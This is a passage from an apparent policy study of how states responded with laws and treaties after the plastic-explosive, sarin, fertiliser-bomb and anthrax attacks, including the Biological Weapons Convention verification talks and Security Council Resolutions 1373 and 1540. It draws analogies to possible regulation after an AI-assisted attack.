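The plastic explosives convention is the closest precedent for a binding input control after a terrorist attack. It covered a material that attackers had used, and it bound states with different alliances and interests. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few states made plastic explosives, and production was mostly in factories that governments already supervised. The required additive made up a tiny part of the product, so the cost was probably small. Chemists already knew of suitable additives, and ICAO had lawyers, a regular assembly and experience with security treaties.

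Governments also gave up almost nothing that they valued. The convention covers military stocks, so in form it is partly a capability limit, but armies could still make as much explosive as they liked, and marked explosive works as well as unmarked. A limit on the size of AI models would take away what governments and companies want from them. A rule that chips carry identification would be closer to the convention, since it could leave the chips as useful as before.

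The Lockerbie bombing is an imperfect example of terrorism because a state was implicated. In 2001 a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and in 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials. States had agreed on the treaty to mark plastic explosives before American and Scottish prosecutors brought charges in November 1991. They could do so because the treaty did not require them to agree on who was responsible, which would also help after an AI-assisted attack whose perpetrators were in dispute.

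Bringing the suspects to trial took much longer. Libya said the Montreal Convention entitled it to investigate its own citizens. The United States and the United Kingdom did not trust a state they suspected of ordering the attack. In 1992 the Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to demand that Libya hand over the suspects, and imposed sanctions. Libya gave them up in 1999. The duty to prosecute or extradite works badly when the state holding the suspects may have been involved in the crime.

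### Fertiliser and other common chemicals

In April 1995 a truck bomb made mostly from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. A year later Congress passed an antiterrorism law that banned unmarked plastic explosives, as the 1991 treaty required, although the bomber had not relied on them. There was no agreed remedy for fertiliser, and the law ordered only a study of whether additives could make it easier to trace or harder to detonate.

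In December 2007, Congress directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The U.S. Code's *Deadlines for Regulations* gave DHS one year to issue a final rule. According to the Federal Register (2019), DHS asked for public comments in 2008 and published a proposal in August 2011. Under the proposal, buyers and sellers would have had to register, and the government would have checked them against its terrorist database. Sellers would have had to refuse anyone without a registration number and keep records of each sale for two years.

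CISA, the federal agency responsible for the rule, still calls the programme "proposed" on its web page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*. DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) lists the rule under "Long-Term Actions", and the final version is nearly 17 years overdue. Some of the law's prohibitions have therefore not taken effect, because another section of the U.S. Code delays them until six months after a final rule. Farmers, mining companies and makers of first-aid products all use ammonium nitrate, so the rule would burden many people with no connection to terrorism, which probably explains much of the delay.

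A related American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, did take effect but has since ended. Set up in 2007, it applied to factories and stores whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. The government classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 such sites as high-risk and required them to meet 18 security standards, accept inspections and have staff checked against the terrorist watchlist.

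Congress had to renew the programme's legal authority periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to do so, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. He argued that companies already have an incentive to protect dangerous chemicals, and he wanted the bill to include a measure against duplicate federal programmes. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) predicted that Congress would renew the authority by September. Congress had still not done so three years later, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by its auditor, GAO.

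CISA told the auditors that it can no longer require companies to assess their security or fix weaknesses. It now relies on voluntary services, and the staff available for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended that the agency find a way for companies to voluntarily have workers checked against the watchlist, since the list is secret and companies cannot check it themselves. DHS rejected the recommendation, citing the lack of a legal framework.

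There is little evidence of what the programme achieved. Its staff checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, at a cost of roughly $500,000 a year. A supporter could call that a cheap way to find 13 people who might have been dangerous, while Paul could reply that being on a watchlist does not prove that someone was plotting an attack. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and the auditors found the old inspection data too unreliable to use. With no recent attack on a chemical plant to keep the issue in the news, one senator's objection was enough to end a programme that almost every member of the House supported.

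The European Union went further. In 2008, three years after bombers killed 52 people in London with explosives made from ordinary chemicals, EU governments agreed an action plan on explosives. A 2013 regulation restricted the public's access to certain chemicals above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. A stricter regulation in 2019 extended the restrictions on public sales to ammonium nitrate and imposed duties on online marketplaces.

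EU regulations bind every member state directly, without national ratification, and most need only a qualified majority of governments. The member states had accepted this arrangement long before the bombings. The proposal also had an economic purpose, because differences between national rules interfered with trade in the EU's single market. Still, eight years passed between the London bombings and the first regulation. Businesses and farmers can still buy the chemicals for their work. The man who killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo in 2011 had registered a farm and bought the fertiliser as a farmer. A rule requiring AI companies to check their customers would face the same problem if an attacker set up a plausible research firm.

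### Security standards and the Beijing Convention

ICAO can also make rules much faster than by treaty. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, lets its Council adopt technical standards as annexes by a two-thirds vote, and no parliament has to ratify them. The Council adopted Annex 17, which covers security, in 1974 after the wave of hijackings. Within months of the Lockerbie bombing, it tightened its standards on matching bags with passengers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required airports to screen all hold baggage on international flights from 2006.

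These standards are only partly binding. A state that can't or won't meet one must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO cannot fine it. But ICAO has audited states' security since 2002, and other governments can refuse flights from airports they consider unsafe. Because airlines need to land abroad, this threat gives even governments that care little about ICAO's opinion a reason to comply. Nothing similar exists for AI, where a company can often serve foreign customers over the internet without permission from those customers' governments.

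The 11 September attacks also led to a new criminal treaty. The Beijing Convention of 2010 makes it a crime to use an airliner as a weapon, to release biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from an aircraft, or to use them against one. It also covers some unlawful transport of such weapons by air. Its definition of air navigation facilities includes data and computer systems, so it covers some cyberattacks too. As under earlier treaties, parties must prosecute or extradite suspects.

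The convention would help little against the railway-station attackers, who used no aircraft. It also barely regulates laboratories and suppliers, apart from the rules on transport by air. States adopted it nine years after the September 11 attacks, and it entered into force only in July 2018.

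## What did Japan and other states do after the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack?

The closest precedent for the railway-station attack happened in Tokyo on 20 March 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on crowded underground trains. Aum was a Japanese sect whose founder, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. Thirteen people died. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives more than 5,800 injured, the number who received payments under a law for Aum's victims. Accounts from the 1990s often give 12 deaths and about 5,000 injured.

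Aum had already released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, on 27 June 1994, killing eight people and injuring about 140. A few months earlier, its members had tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but their sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated them instead, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The Matsumoto attack led to no new law. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and few people thought of terrorism. After the Tokyo attack, the police were almost certain within days that Aum was responsible. An AI-assisted release of a pathogen might at first look more like Matsumoto than Tokyo, since doctors could mistake the outbreak for a natural one.

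### Why the biological weapons failed

Aum also worked for years on anthrax and botulinum toxin. It released both, and nobody is known to have died. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, drew on long interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the chemical and biological programmes mainly to skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum also made basic mistakes. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 came from a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people.

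Danzig concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. If so, a group like Aum, which made chemical weapons without AI but failed to make biological ones, would gain more from an AI model's help in biology than in chemistry. But the skill Aum lacked was partly manual, as it was for the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

### Raids, a sarin law and religious politics

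Police began raiding Aum's premises on 22 March. They had planned searches before the attack, which Aum carried out partly to disrupt the investigation. Mullins's *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* counts some 2,000 officers in the first operation and more than 200 arrests by 16 May, the day police caught Asahara. Officers often arrested followers for minor offences to question them about serious ones. The constitutional scholar Okudaira notes in *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan* that this practice conflicts with constitutional protections if the police use it without limits. Still, the arrests and the later trials rested on ordinary criminal law.

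Japan had no specific ban on making or possessing sarin, so the government needed one new law at once. The *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995) became law on 21 April, a month after the attack, and made it a crime to produce, possess or release such substances. Of all the measures that followed, this law is the one most clearly caused by the attack. It bound only people in Japan, and no organised interest group had a reason to oppose it.

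Prosecutors and the governor of Tokyo then asked a court to take away Aum's status as a religious corporation under the Religious Corporations Act of 1951. The court agreed in October 1995, and the Supreme Court upheld the order three months later. By March 1996 Aum was bankrupt. It had lost its property and tax privileges, but its followers could still meet and worship.

The government also amended the Religious Corporations Act. Religious organisations had resisted changes since 1958, and most observers expected a review to take years, but an advisory council finished its report in about five months and parliament passed the amendment on 8 December 1995. The amendment put religious groups active in more than one prefecture under the education ministry. They had to submit annual accounts, and officials gained powers to question them.

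Hardly any of this related to what Aum had done. Okudaira found the connection "extremely limited", and seven of the council's 15 members signed a letter protesting the bill. Soka Gakkai, the largest of Japan's new religions, supported the main opposition party, which had won more proportional votes than the Liberal Democratic Party in the July 1995 election. Many observers thought the Liberal Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, wanted to curb Soka Gakkai's influence, as *Living in a Post-Aum World* (Kisala, 1996) also reported. In Kingdon's terms, the attack opened a policy window, and politicians used it for a proposal about a different problem. After an AI-assisted attack, a government could likewise pass rules that advance its side in an old dispute with technology companies but do little to stop terrorists.

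### The ban that failed

Many politicians wanted to go further and outlaw Aum under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act. Parliament had passed the law in 1952 to use against communists, but no government had used it to ban an organisation. A ban would have stopped members from recruiting, raising money or publishing their teachings. Nearly 80% of the public supported a ban in a November 1995 poll, according to The Japan Times' *Confessions, cooperation helped Aum evade antisubversive law* (1997). The Public Security Investigation Agency, the Justice Ministry body that monitors subversive groups, requested one in July 1996.

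On 31 January 1997, the seven members of an independent commission unanimously refused to ban Aum. The Japan Times' *Commission preserves Aum Shinrikyo from ban* (1997) reports that they accepted that Aum had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a group and for a political purpose. But the law also required a clear danger of further attacks in the near future, and the agency seeking the ban had shown only a vague danger. By then Asahara and his closest associates were in custody, and the police had recently caught four of seven fugitives, who said they were tired of running. The cult was bankrupt and had moved out of its buildings.

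The commission's caution fits Japan's earlier experience with security laws. The Peace Preservation Law of 1925 originally targeted communists and radical socialists. Police later used it against Buddhists, Christians and small Shinto sects whose beliefs they considered disloyal, and in 1941 the government widened it for that purpose. The Allied occupation had it abolished in 1945. When the government proposed the Subversive Activities Prevention Act in 1952, demonstrators across the country warned that the police state was coming back. Okudaira pointed out that the new act forbade members of a banned group to do anything "for the sake of the organization", much as the 1928 version of the old law had.

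Critics in the 1990s drew the same parallel. The agency had lost staff since the 1970s, and some critics suspected that it needed a new enemy after the Cold War. Lawyers' associations and most religious bodies opposed the ban. The prime minister, Tomiichi Murayama, led a Socialist party that had fought the 1952 law, although he eventually let the process go ahead. Public opinion did not restrain the government, but an independent body stopped the ban by applying a legal test that parliament had written after the war.

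The restraint lasted less than three years. In August 1997, the agency said that Aum had reopened regional offices and had about 500 live-in followers and 5,000 others, according to The Japan Times' *Aum regaining strength, surveillance operation reveals* (1997). The agency had an interest in showing that the cult was still dangerous, but residents of several towns were also campaigning to keep Aum members out. In December 1999, parliament passed a law on groups that had committed "indiscriminate mass murder" within the past ten years. The law allows the authorities to monitor such a group and inspect its premises without a warrant, according to The Japan Times' *Aum's request to end surveillance is rejected* (2001).

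The commission that had refused to ban Aum put it under surveillance on 28 January 2000, and a Tokyo court rejected the cult's first challenge in 2001. The order lasts three years at a time, and the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* records its seventh renewal in January 2021, more than 25 years after the attack. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, argued in *Tokyo subway attack responses 'eroded freedoms'* (2012) that politicians seeking more state control had helped to shape the response. The 1999 law, which parliament justified by the 1995 attack, does limit surveillance to groups that have already committed mass murder and are still influenced by their old leader.

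### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention was complete before Aum killed anyone with sarin. More than 130 states signed it in January 1993, after long negotiations over military arsenals, so the Tokyo attack did not influence its text. At most, the attack could affect which governments ratified the convention and when.

Japan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in September 1995. Its parliament had approved the convention that spring, within a month of the attack according to a statement by President Clinton. The attack may well have shortened the debate, but Japan had begun the work earlier. The law that applies the convention in Japan, the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), dates from 5 April, 16 days after the attack and before the sarin law. Officials could hardly have drafted its detailed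 controls on chemicals in that time. Japan would probably have joined without the attack, perhaps some months later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. Japan was one of the 65, but 62 states had already ratified by September 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, and more soon followed. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Without Japan, this would probably have happened a few weeks later.

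The US Senate is a better test of whether the attack changed minds, because the convention had determined opponents there. According to *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997), the convention sat in the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed it. The committee released it in April 1996 because Senator John Kerry had made its release part of a bargain over a State Department bill, and the Senate agreed to vote by mid-September.

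Clinton now used the terrorism argument, saying in August 1996 that the convention would make it "much more difficult for terrorists to acquire chemical weapons" and citing Japan's ratification after the Tokyo attack. The journalist Matthew Rees, in the Washington Examiner's *Chemical Warfare and How Not to Fight It*, called the argument emotionally appealing but "bogus". His article also included a prediction that the treaty would pass because no senator would want to look soft on terrorism just before an election. Instead, Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty, opponents claimed to have the votes to defeat it, and on 12 September the White House withdrew it from consideration.

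Seven months later the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. The main change was that Hungary's ratification had set a deadline. The convention, which the United States had championed, would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. Krepon writes that only this date focused the White House on the problem. The administration then accepted 28 conditions that the Senate attached to its approval, and Helms demanded a reorganisation of the State Department in return for letting the convention out of his committee again.

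Clinton marked the second anniversary of the Tokyo attack by urging the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. In his *Statement on the Anniversary of the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo, Japan* (1997), he said that the convention would destroy the stockpiles from which terrorists might get weapons, make the chemicals harder to buy, improve warning of plots and give police new powers. Destroying stockpiles would not have helped in Tokyo, since Aum made its own sarin. The attack may have swayed one or two undecided senators, but the treaty failed in September 1996 even though supporters had made the terrorism argument, and it passed after the deadline gave both parties a reason to bargain. In the Senate, the attack was mostly an additional argument for a treaty that Clinton had other reasons to support.

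### How the convention binds private actors

Article VII of the convention also requires each state to ban everyone on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Each state must back this ban with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. States therefore prosecute terrorists under national law, such as Japan's act or the implementing law that the US Congress passed in October 1998, rather than under the treaty itself.

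The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to collect information from companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities, and international inspectors can visit many of those sites. (The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.) A secret plant like Aum's would not be on any government's list. National licensing might make it harder for such a group to buy ingredients, but Aum bought its chemicals through companies it controlled, which a clerk checking the paperwork could have taken for real businesses.

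States could accept such strict rules partly because many no longer wanted the weapons. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of the American arsenal in 1985, eight years before the signing, and the chemical industry supported the convention. Neither condition holds for advanced AI models, so the Tokyo attack shows little about how states would react if a terrorist used one.

One later treaty, the UN's Terrorist Bombings Convention of December 1997, does cover chemical attacks by private groups. It requires states to prosecute or extradite people who attack public places with lethal devices, including those that release toxic chemicals or biological agents. The United States had proposed the treaty after a truck bomb killed 19 American servicemen in Saudi Arabia in June 1996, so the Tokyo attack was at most a contributing cause.

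### Preparedness in the United States

The attack had clearer effects on American domestic policy. In June 1995, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39, which gave the highest priority to detecting, preventing and managing terrorist attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also put the FBI in charge of responding to attacks in the United States and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of dealing with their consequences. The Oklahoma City bombing had happened two months earlier, so the directive cannot be attributed to the Tokyo attack alone.

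The 1996 preparedness law was more closely connected to the Tokyo attack. Senate investigators held hearings on Aum in the autumn of 1995, and Senators Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici then sponsored a programme to train police, firefighters and medical workers in 120 large cities to handle chemical and biological attacks. Clinton signed the law on 23 September 1996, eleven days after his administration withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention from the Senate. Lugar had worked hard for both, but the training programme offered money to cities in every region and needed only a simple majority, while the treaty needed two thirds of the Senate and would open American factories to foreign inspectors.

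## What did the 2001 anthrax letters change?

In the autumn of 2001, someone killed five people in the United States by mailing a few grams of anthrax powder. The letters are the nearest precedent for an AI-assisted release of a pathogen because they are the only modern biological attack that both caused deaths and led a major power to rewrite its laws. Aum Shinrikyo had earlier spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons without killing anyone with them.

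### The letters and the investigation

The sender posted two batches of letters containing anthrax spores in New Jersey, one around 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the other around 9 October. The recipients included NBC News, the New York Post and the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax. Eleven had inhaled the spores, of whom five died, and eleven had caught the disease through the skin, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Two of the dead worked at the Washington sorting centre that handled the Senate letters.

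The notes inside praised Allah and called for death to America, so many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. But the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used, and by mid-December the White House said the source looked increasingly domestic. The FBI then spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government settled with him for about $5.8 million in 2008.

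Genetic testing eventually led investigators to a US Army laboratory instead. When researchers grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual, and sequencing showed that these carried particular mutations. The FBI had collected about 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for the same mutations. The few samples with the full set traced back to one flask at the army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to the government's summary, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), by 2007 investigators had tied the letters to a batch of spores that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had created and kept.

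Ivins took his own life in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, after its task force had put in more than 600,000 hours of work, and concluded that he had acted alone. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The government's case also relies on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory. Leahy, one of the intended victims, said in 2008 that he did not believe Ivins had acted alone. Ivins remains the official and most likely culprit, but the attribution is weaker than a conviction would be.

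### New laws at home

Congress acted long before any of this was known. On 26 October 2001, three weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad counter-terrorism law. Section 817 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people, including convicted felons and most citizens of countries that the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism, from possessing listed pathogens.

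Before that, prosecutors had to prove that the owner meant to use the agent as a weapon. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by post, and prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, but laboratories that already held them did not have to tell anyone. In 1999 the Clinton administration proposed a possession offence, without success. As with Japan's religious corporations law, an attack made it possible to pass a proposal that officials already had, though this time the proposal concerned the weapon the attacker had used.

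The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which Bush signed in June 2002, went further. Only one member of the House and no senator voted against the final text. When the letters arrived, the government had no complete record of which laboratories held anthrax. The law required every laboratory that held a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on a government list, to register, meet security standards and allow access only to people the Justice Department had checked. It also gave states and hospitals money to prepare for attacks, enlarged the national stockpile of medicines and tightened rules on imported food.

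Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches. Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that the government could promise to buy such products before they were finished. The first large contract, worth $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, went to a small company, VaxGen. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006.

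Estimates put federal spending on civilian biodefence at roughly $400 million to $700 million in the 2001 fiscal year, depending on what the analyst counts, and at more than $7 billion in 2005. About $2.5 billion of the 2005 total was BioShield money that agencies could spend over several years. Spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health rose from about $50 million to about $1.5 billion in two years. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the money was drawing research away from more common diseases.

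The select agent rules were a serious input control, and they remained in force after the alarm that produced them faded. They would probably not have stopped Ivins, who had every permission he needed. The spending also gave more people access to dangerous pathogens, and so the same opportunity Ivins had. President Obama did not order stricter vetting of people who work with the most dangerous agents until July 2010, five months after the FBI closed the case, and the rules requiring continuous assessment of their suitability followed in 2012. An AI company that gives only approved biologists access to its strongest models is similarly vulnerable to an insider who already has approval.

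### A protocol already refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It has 189 parties and no binding way to verify compliance, only yearly declarations that many states don't submit. Article IV requires each party to prohibit the same activities on its territory, so states were formally required to legislate against private weapon-makers long before the letters. The United States joined in 1975 but did not pass a law making these activities crimes until 1990.

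The negotiators of 1972 cared little about the lack of inspectors because they thought biological weapons had limited military value. Later discoveries, above all of a huge secret Soviet programme, changed that view, and in 1995 a group open to all parties began to negotiate a verification protocol. The parties agreed on little at first. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) put disputed text in square brackets, including the deadline for a state's first declaration, the organisation that would receive it, and the word "verification".

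By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned this into a complete text of about 200 pages. Each state would have had to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its main vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous pathogens. Staff of a new international organisation would have made short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites. If a declaration looked wrong, other parties could have asked for clarification and then for a visit. Any party could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility, subject to rules on approval by the organisation's executive council.

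On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, even if it was redrafted. His government argued that the protocol would not detect cheating, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, a weapons programme can fit into a small building, and its staff can clean up before visitors arrive. It also argued that the visits would expose trade secrets and the weak points of American biodefence, and feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

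The first argument has some force, because an inspector learns very little from finding a clean fermenter. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, and several European allies wanted the text despite seeing flaws in it. The American wish for secrecy was genuine. In early September 2001 The New York Times revealed that US agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether a terrorist could do the same, and were planning to make a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain. Washington regarded all of this work as defensive, but other governments might have disagreed if they had read a full declaration of it.

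### After the letters

The attacks did not change the American position. On 1 November 2001, with people still falling ill, Bush proposed ways to strengthen the convention without the protocol. He asked every party to pass strict criminal laws against private use of biological weapons and make extradition easier. He also wanted a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, better oversight of dangerous pathogens and a code of ethics for scientists. Most of these proposals would have required countries to pass laws or imposed some weaker duty, and none would have opened an American laboratory to foreign inspectors.

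The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. John Bolton, a US under-secretary of state, accused several countries by name of violating the convention and ruled out a return to the protocol. On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. This astonished the other parties, including close allies, and the conference suspended its work for a year rather than break up. When it resumed in November 2002, the parties agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and the security of pathogens.

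The United States refused the protocol before the attack and confirmed the refusal while many people still suspected foreigners. It therefore could not have refused because the culprit was an American insider and it had nothing to gain from bargaining abroad. The insider theory did shape the later response. Once the evidence pointed to Fort Detrick, the fitting remedies were locks, registers and background checks, which Congress could order by itself. Another government could have concluded that biodefence laboratories needed outside scrutiny, since a state's own laboratory had supplied the murderer. But visits under the protocol would have had little chance of detecting a few grams of spores missing from a lawful stock.

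Congress passed the possession offence, the select agent law and BioShield before the FBI identified Ivins as its main suspect, so each responded either to a guess about the attacker or to no particular attacker. The possession rules made sense whoever had posted the letters, but other uses of the letters depended on a suspicion. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council to show how little anthrax had shut down the Senate, then argued that Iraq had made thousands of litres. Iraq had no part in the letters, and Powell did not claim that it had. After an AI-assisted attack, a government could blame a rival's AI company while experts were still arguing over what the model had contributed.

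Powell's speech also supports the strongest argument for the letters' international influence, that they made biological terrorism believable to diplomats. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to legislate against private groups seeking biological weapons, much as Bush had asked the convention's parties to do in November 2001. Officials who had lived through the letters were among those who pressed for the resolution. But the Council had already expressed concern about terrorists and biological materials in Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, six days before the first diagnosis. Resolution 1540 came two and a half years later, after much else had happened. The letters probably made it easier to argue for, but there is no good evidence that it would have failed without them.

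### Verification in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system. At a 2022 conference, its parties agreed to set up a working group to consider compliance, verification and other subjects, along with "possible legally-binding measures". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, said the conference had ended "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript.

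The BWC Working Group has mostly been negotiating plans for further negotiations. Under its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a second group, also open to all parties, would work out ways to check compliance. It would consider on-site checks, mandatory declarations and a possible new agency, much the same ground as the 2001 protocol. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

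At the August 2026 session of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the text in recent sessions. On the last day, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the verification talks would cover. But the group works by consensus, and no agreed paragraph binds any country until the parties adopt the whole report. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

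Meanwhile the convention's parties accuse each other of violations and have no agreed way to settle the disputes. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that NATO countries, above all the United States, were violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he offered no documented evidence. The convention has no inspectors to check the claim.

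## How did Security Council Resolutions 1373 and 1540 bind every state?

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 11 September attacks. The resolution gave every UN member a long list of counter-terrorism duties, which were binding at once because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. By contrast, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about binding checks on compliance since 1995.

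Resolution 1373 requires every state to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, freeze the funds of terrorists and their supporters without delay, deny them refuge, and help other states' investigations. The Council also created a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all fifteen Council members and called on states to report to it within 90 days.

Much of Resolution 1373's text on terrorist financing came from a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1999. The treaty needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four on the day of the September 11 attacks. By putting the treaty's central crime into the resolution, the Council bound about 185 governments that had not ratified the treaty.

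A finished proposal made the speed possible, as Kingdon's account would predict. But the attacks did more than speed up the rules, because governments would have joined a treaty one by one over many years, and some might never have joined.

Before 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII for particular situations, such as Libya's refusal to hand over the Lockerbie suspects, or the conflicts in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, for which it created war crimes tribunals. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), two international lawyers, point out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Resolution 1373 addressed a form of behaviour, wherever it occurred. The resolution also has no end date.

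Governments could agree so quickly partly because the duties fell mainly on private people. No state had to give up weapons or admit inspectors to military sites. The text also does not define terrorism. Governments had quarrelled for decades over whether the word covers armed resistance to occupation, and omitting a definition let them all vote yes and let each decide whom the new laws would target.

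The Counter-Terrorism Committee cannot fine a state that does too little, but its permanent staff of experts visit consenting countries and recommend changes. In 2025 they went to Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat*.

### Pressure through the banks

A month after Resolution 1373, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a much smaller group of governments, found another way to change other countries' laws. The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has no treaty behind it and no power to legislate. At a special meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October 2001, it issued eight recommendations on terrorist financing. These called on countries to carry out Resolution 1373, require banks to report suspicious transactions, attach the sender's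 name to wire transfers, license informal money-transfer businesses and stop terrorists from misusing charities. The FATF added a ninth recommendation, on couriers who carry cash across borders, in 2004.

Officials from other countries evaluate how well each government follows these standards, and the FATF publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks then examine payments from a listed country more closely or stop dealing with its banks. The method was already working against money laundering. In June 2001 the FATF threatened the Philippines with countermeasures unless it passed a law against it by 30 September, and the president signed one on 29 September. Pakistan was on a FATF list from 2018 to 2022, and while listed it passed a series of laws and imprisoned Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism.

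The FATF's standards are legally only recommendations, so they count as informal coordination. But a government that ignores them may face worse consequences than one that neglects a Security Council resolution, because banks almost everywhere need accounts with banks in New York, London and a few other centres. After an AI-assisted attack, a group of states that controlled something else everyone needed, such as advanced computer chips, could press other governments in the same way. The group would still have to show that the pressure prevented attacks. The FATF can establish that a country has passed a law and prosecuted people under it, but terrorist attacks often cost little, and nobody can easily count those that failed for lack of money.

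### The Khan network

Resolution 1540 extended the method of Resolution 1373 to weapons of mass destruction. Datan (2005) recounts in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that in early 2003 Britain suggested a "Counter-Proliferation Committee", modelled on the Counter-Terrorism Committee, to its European partners. That September President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly for a Council resolution requiring all states to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The five permanent members had a first draft in October.

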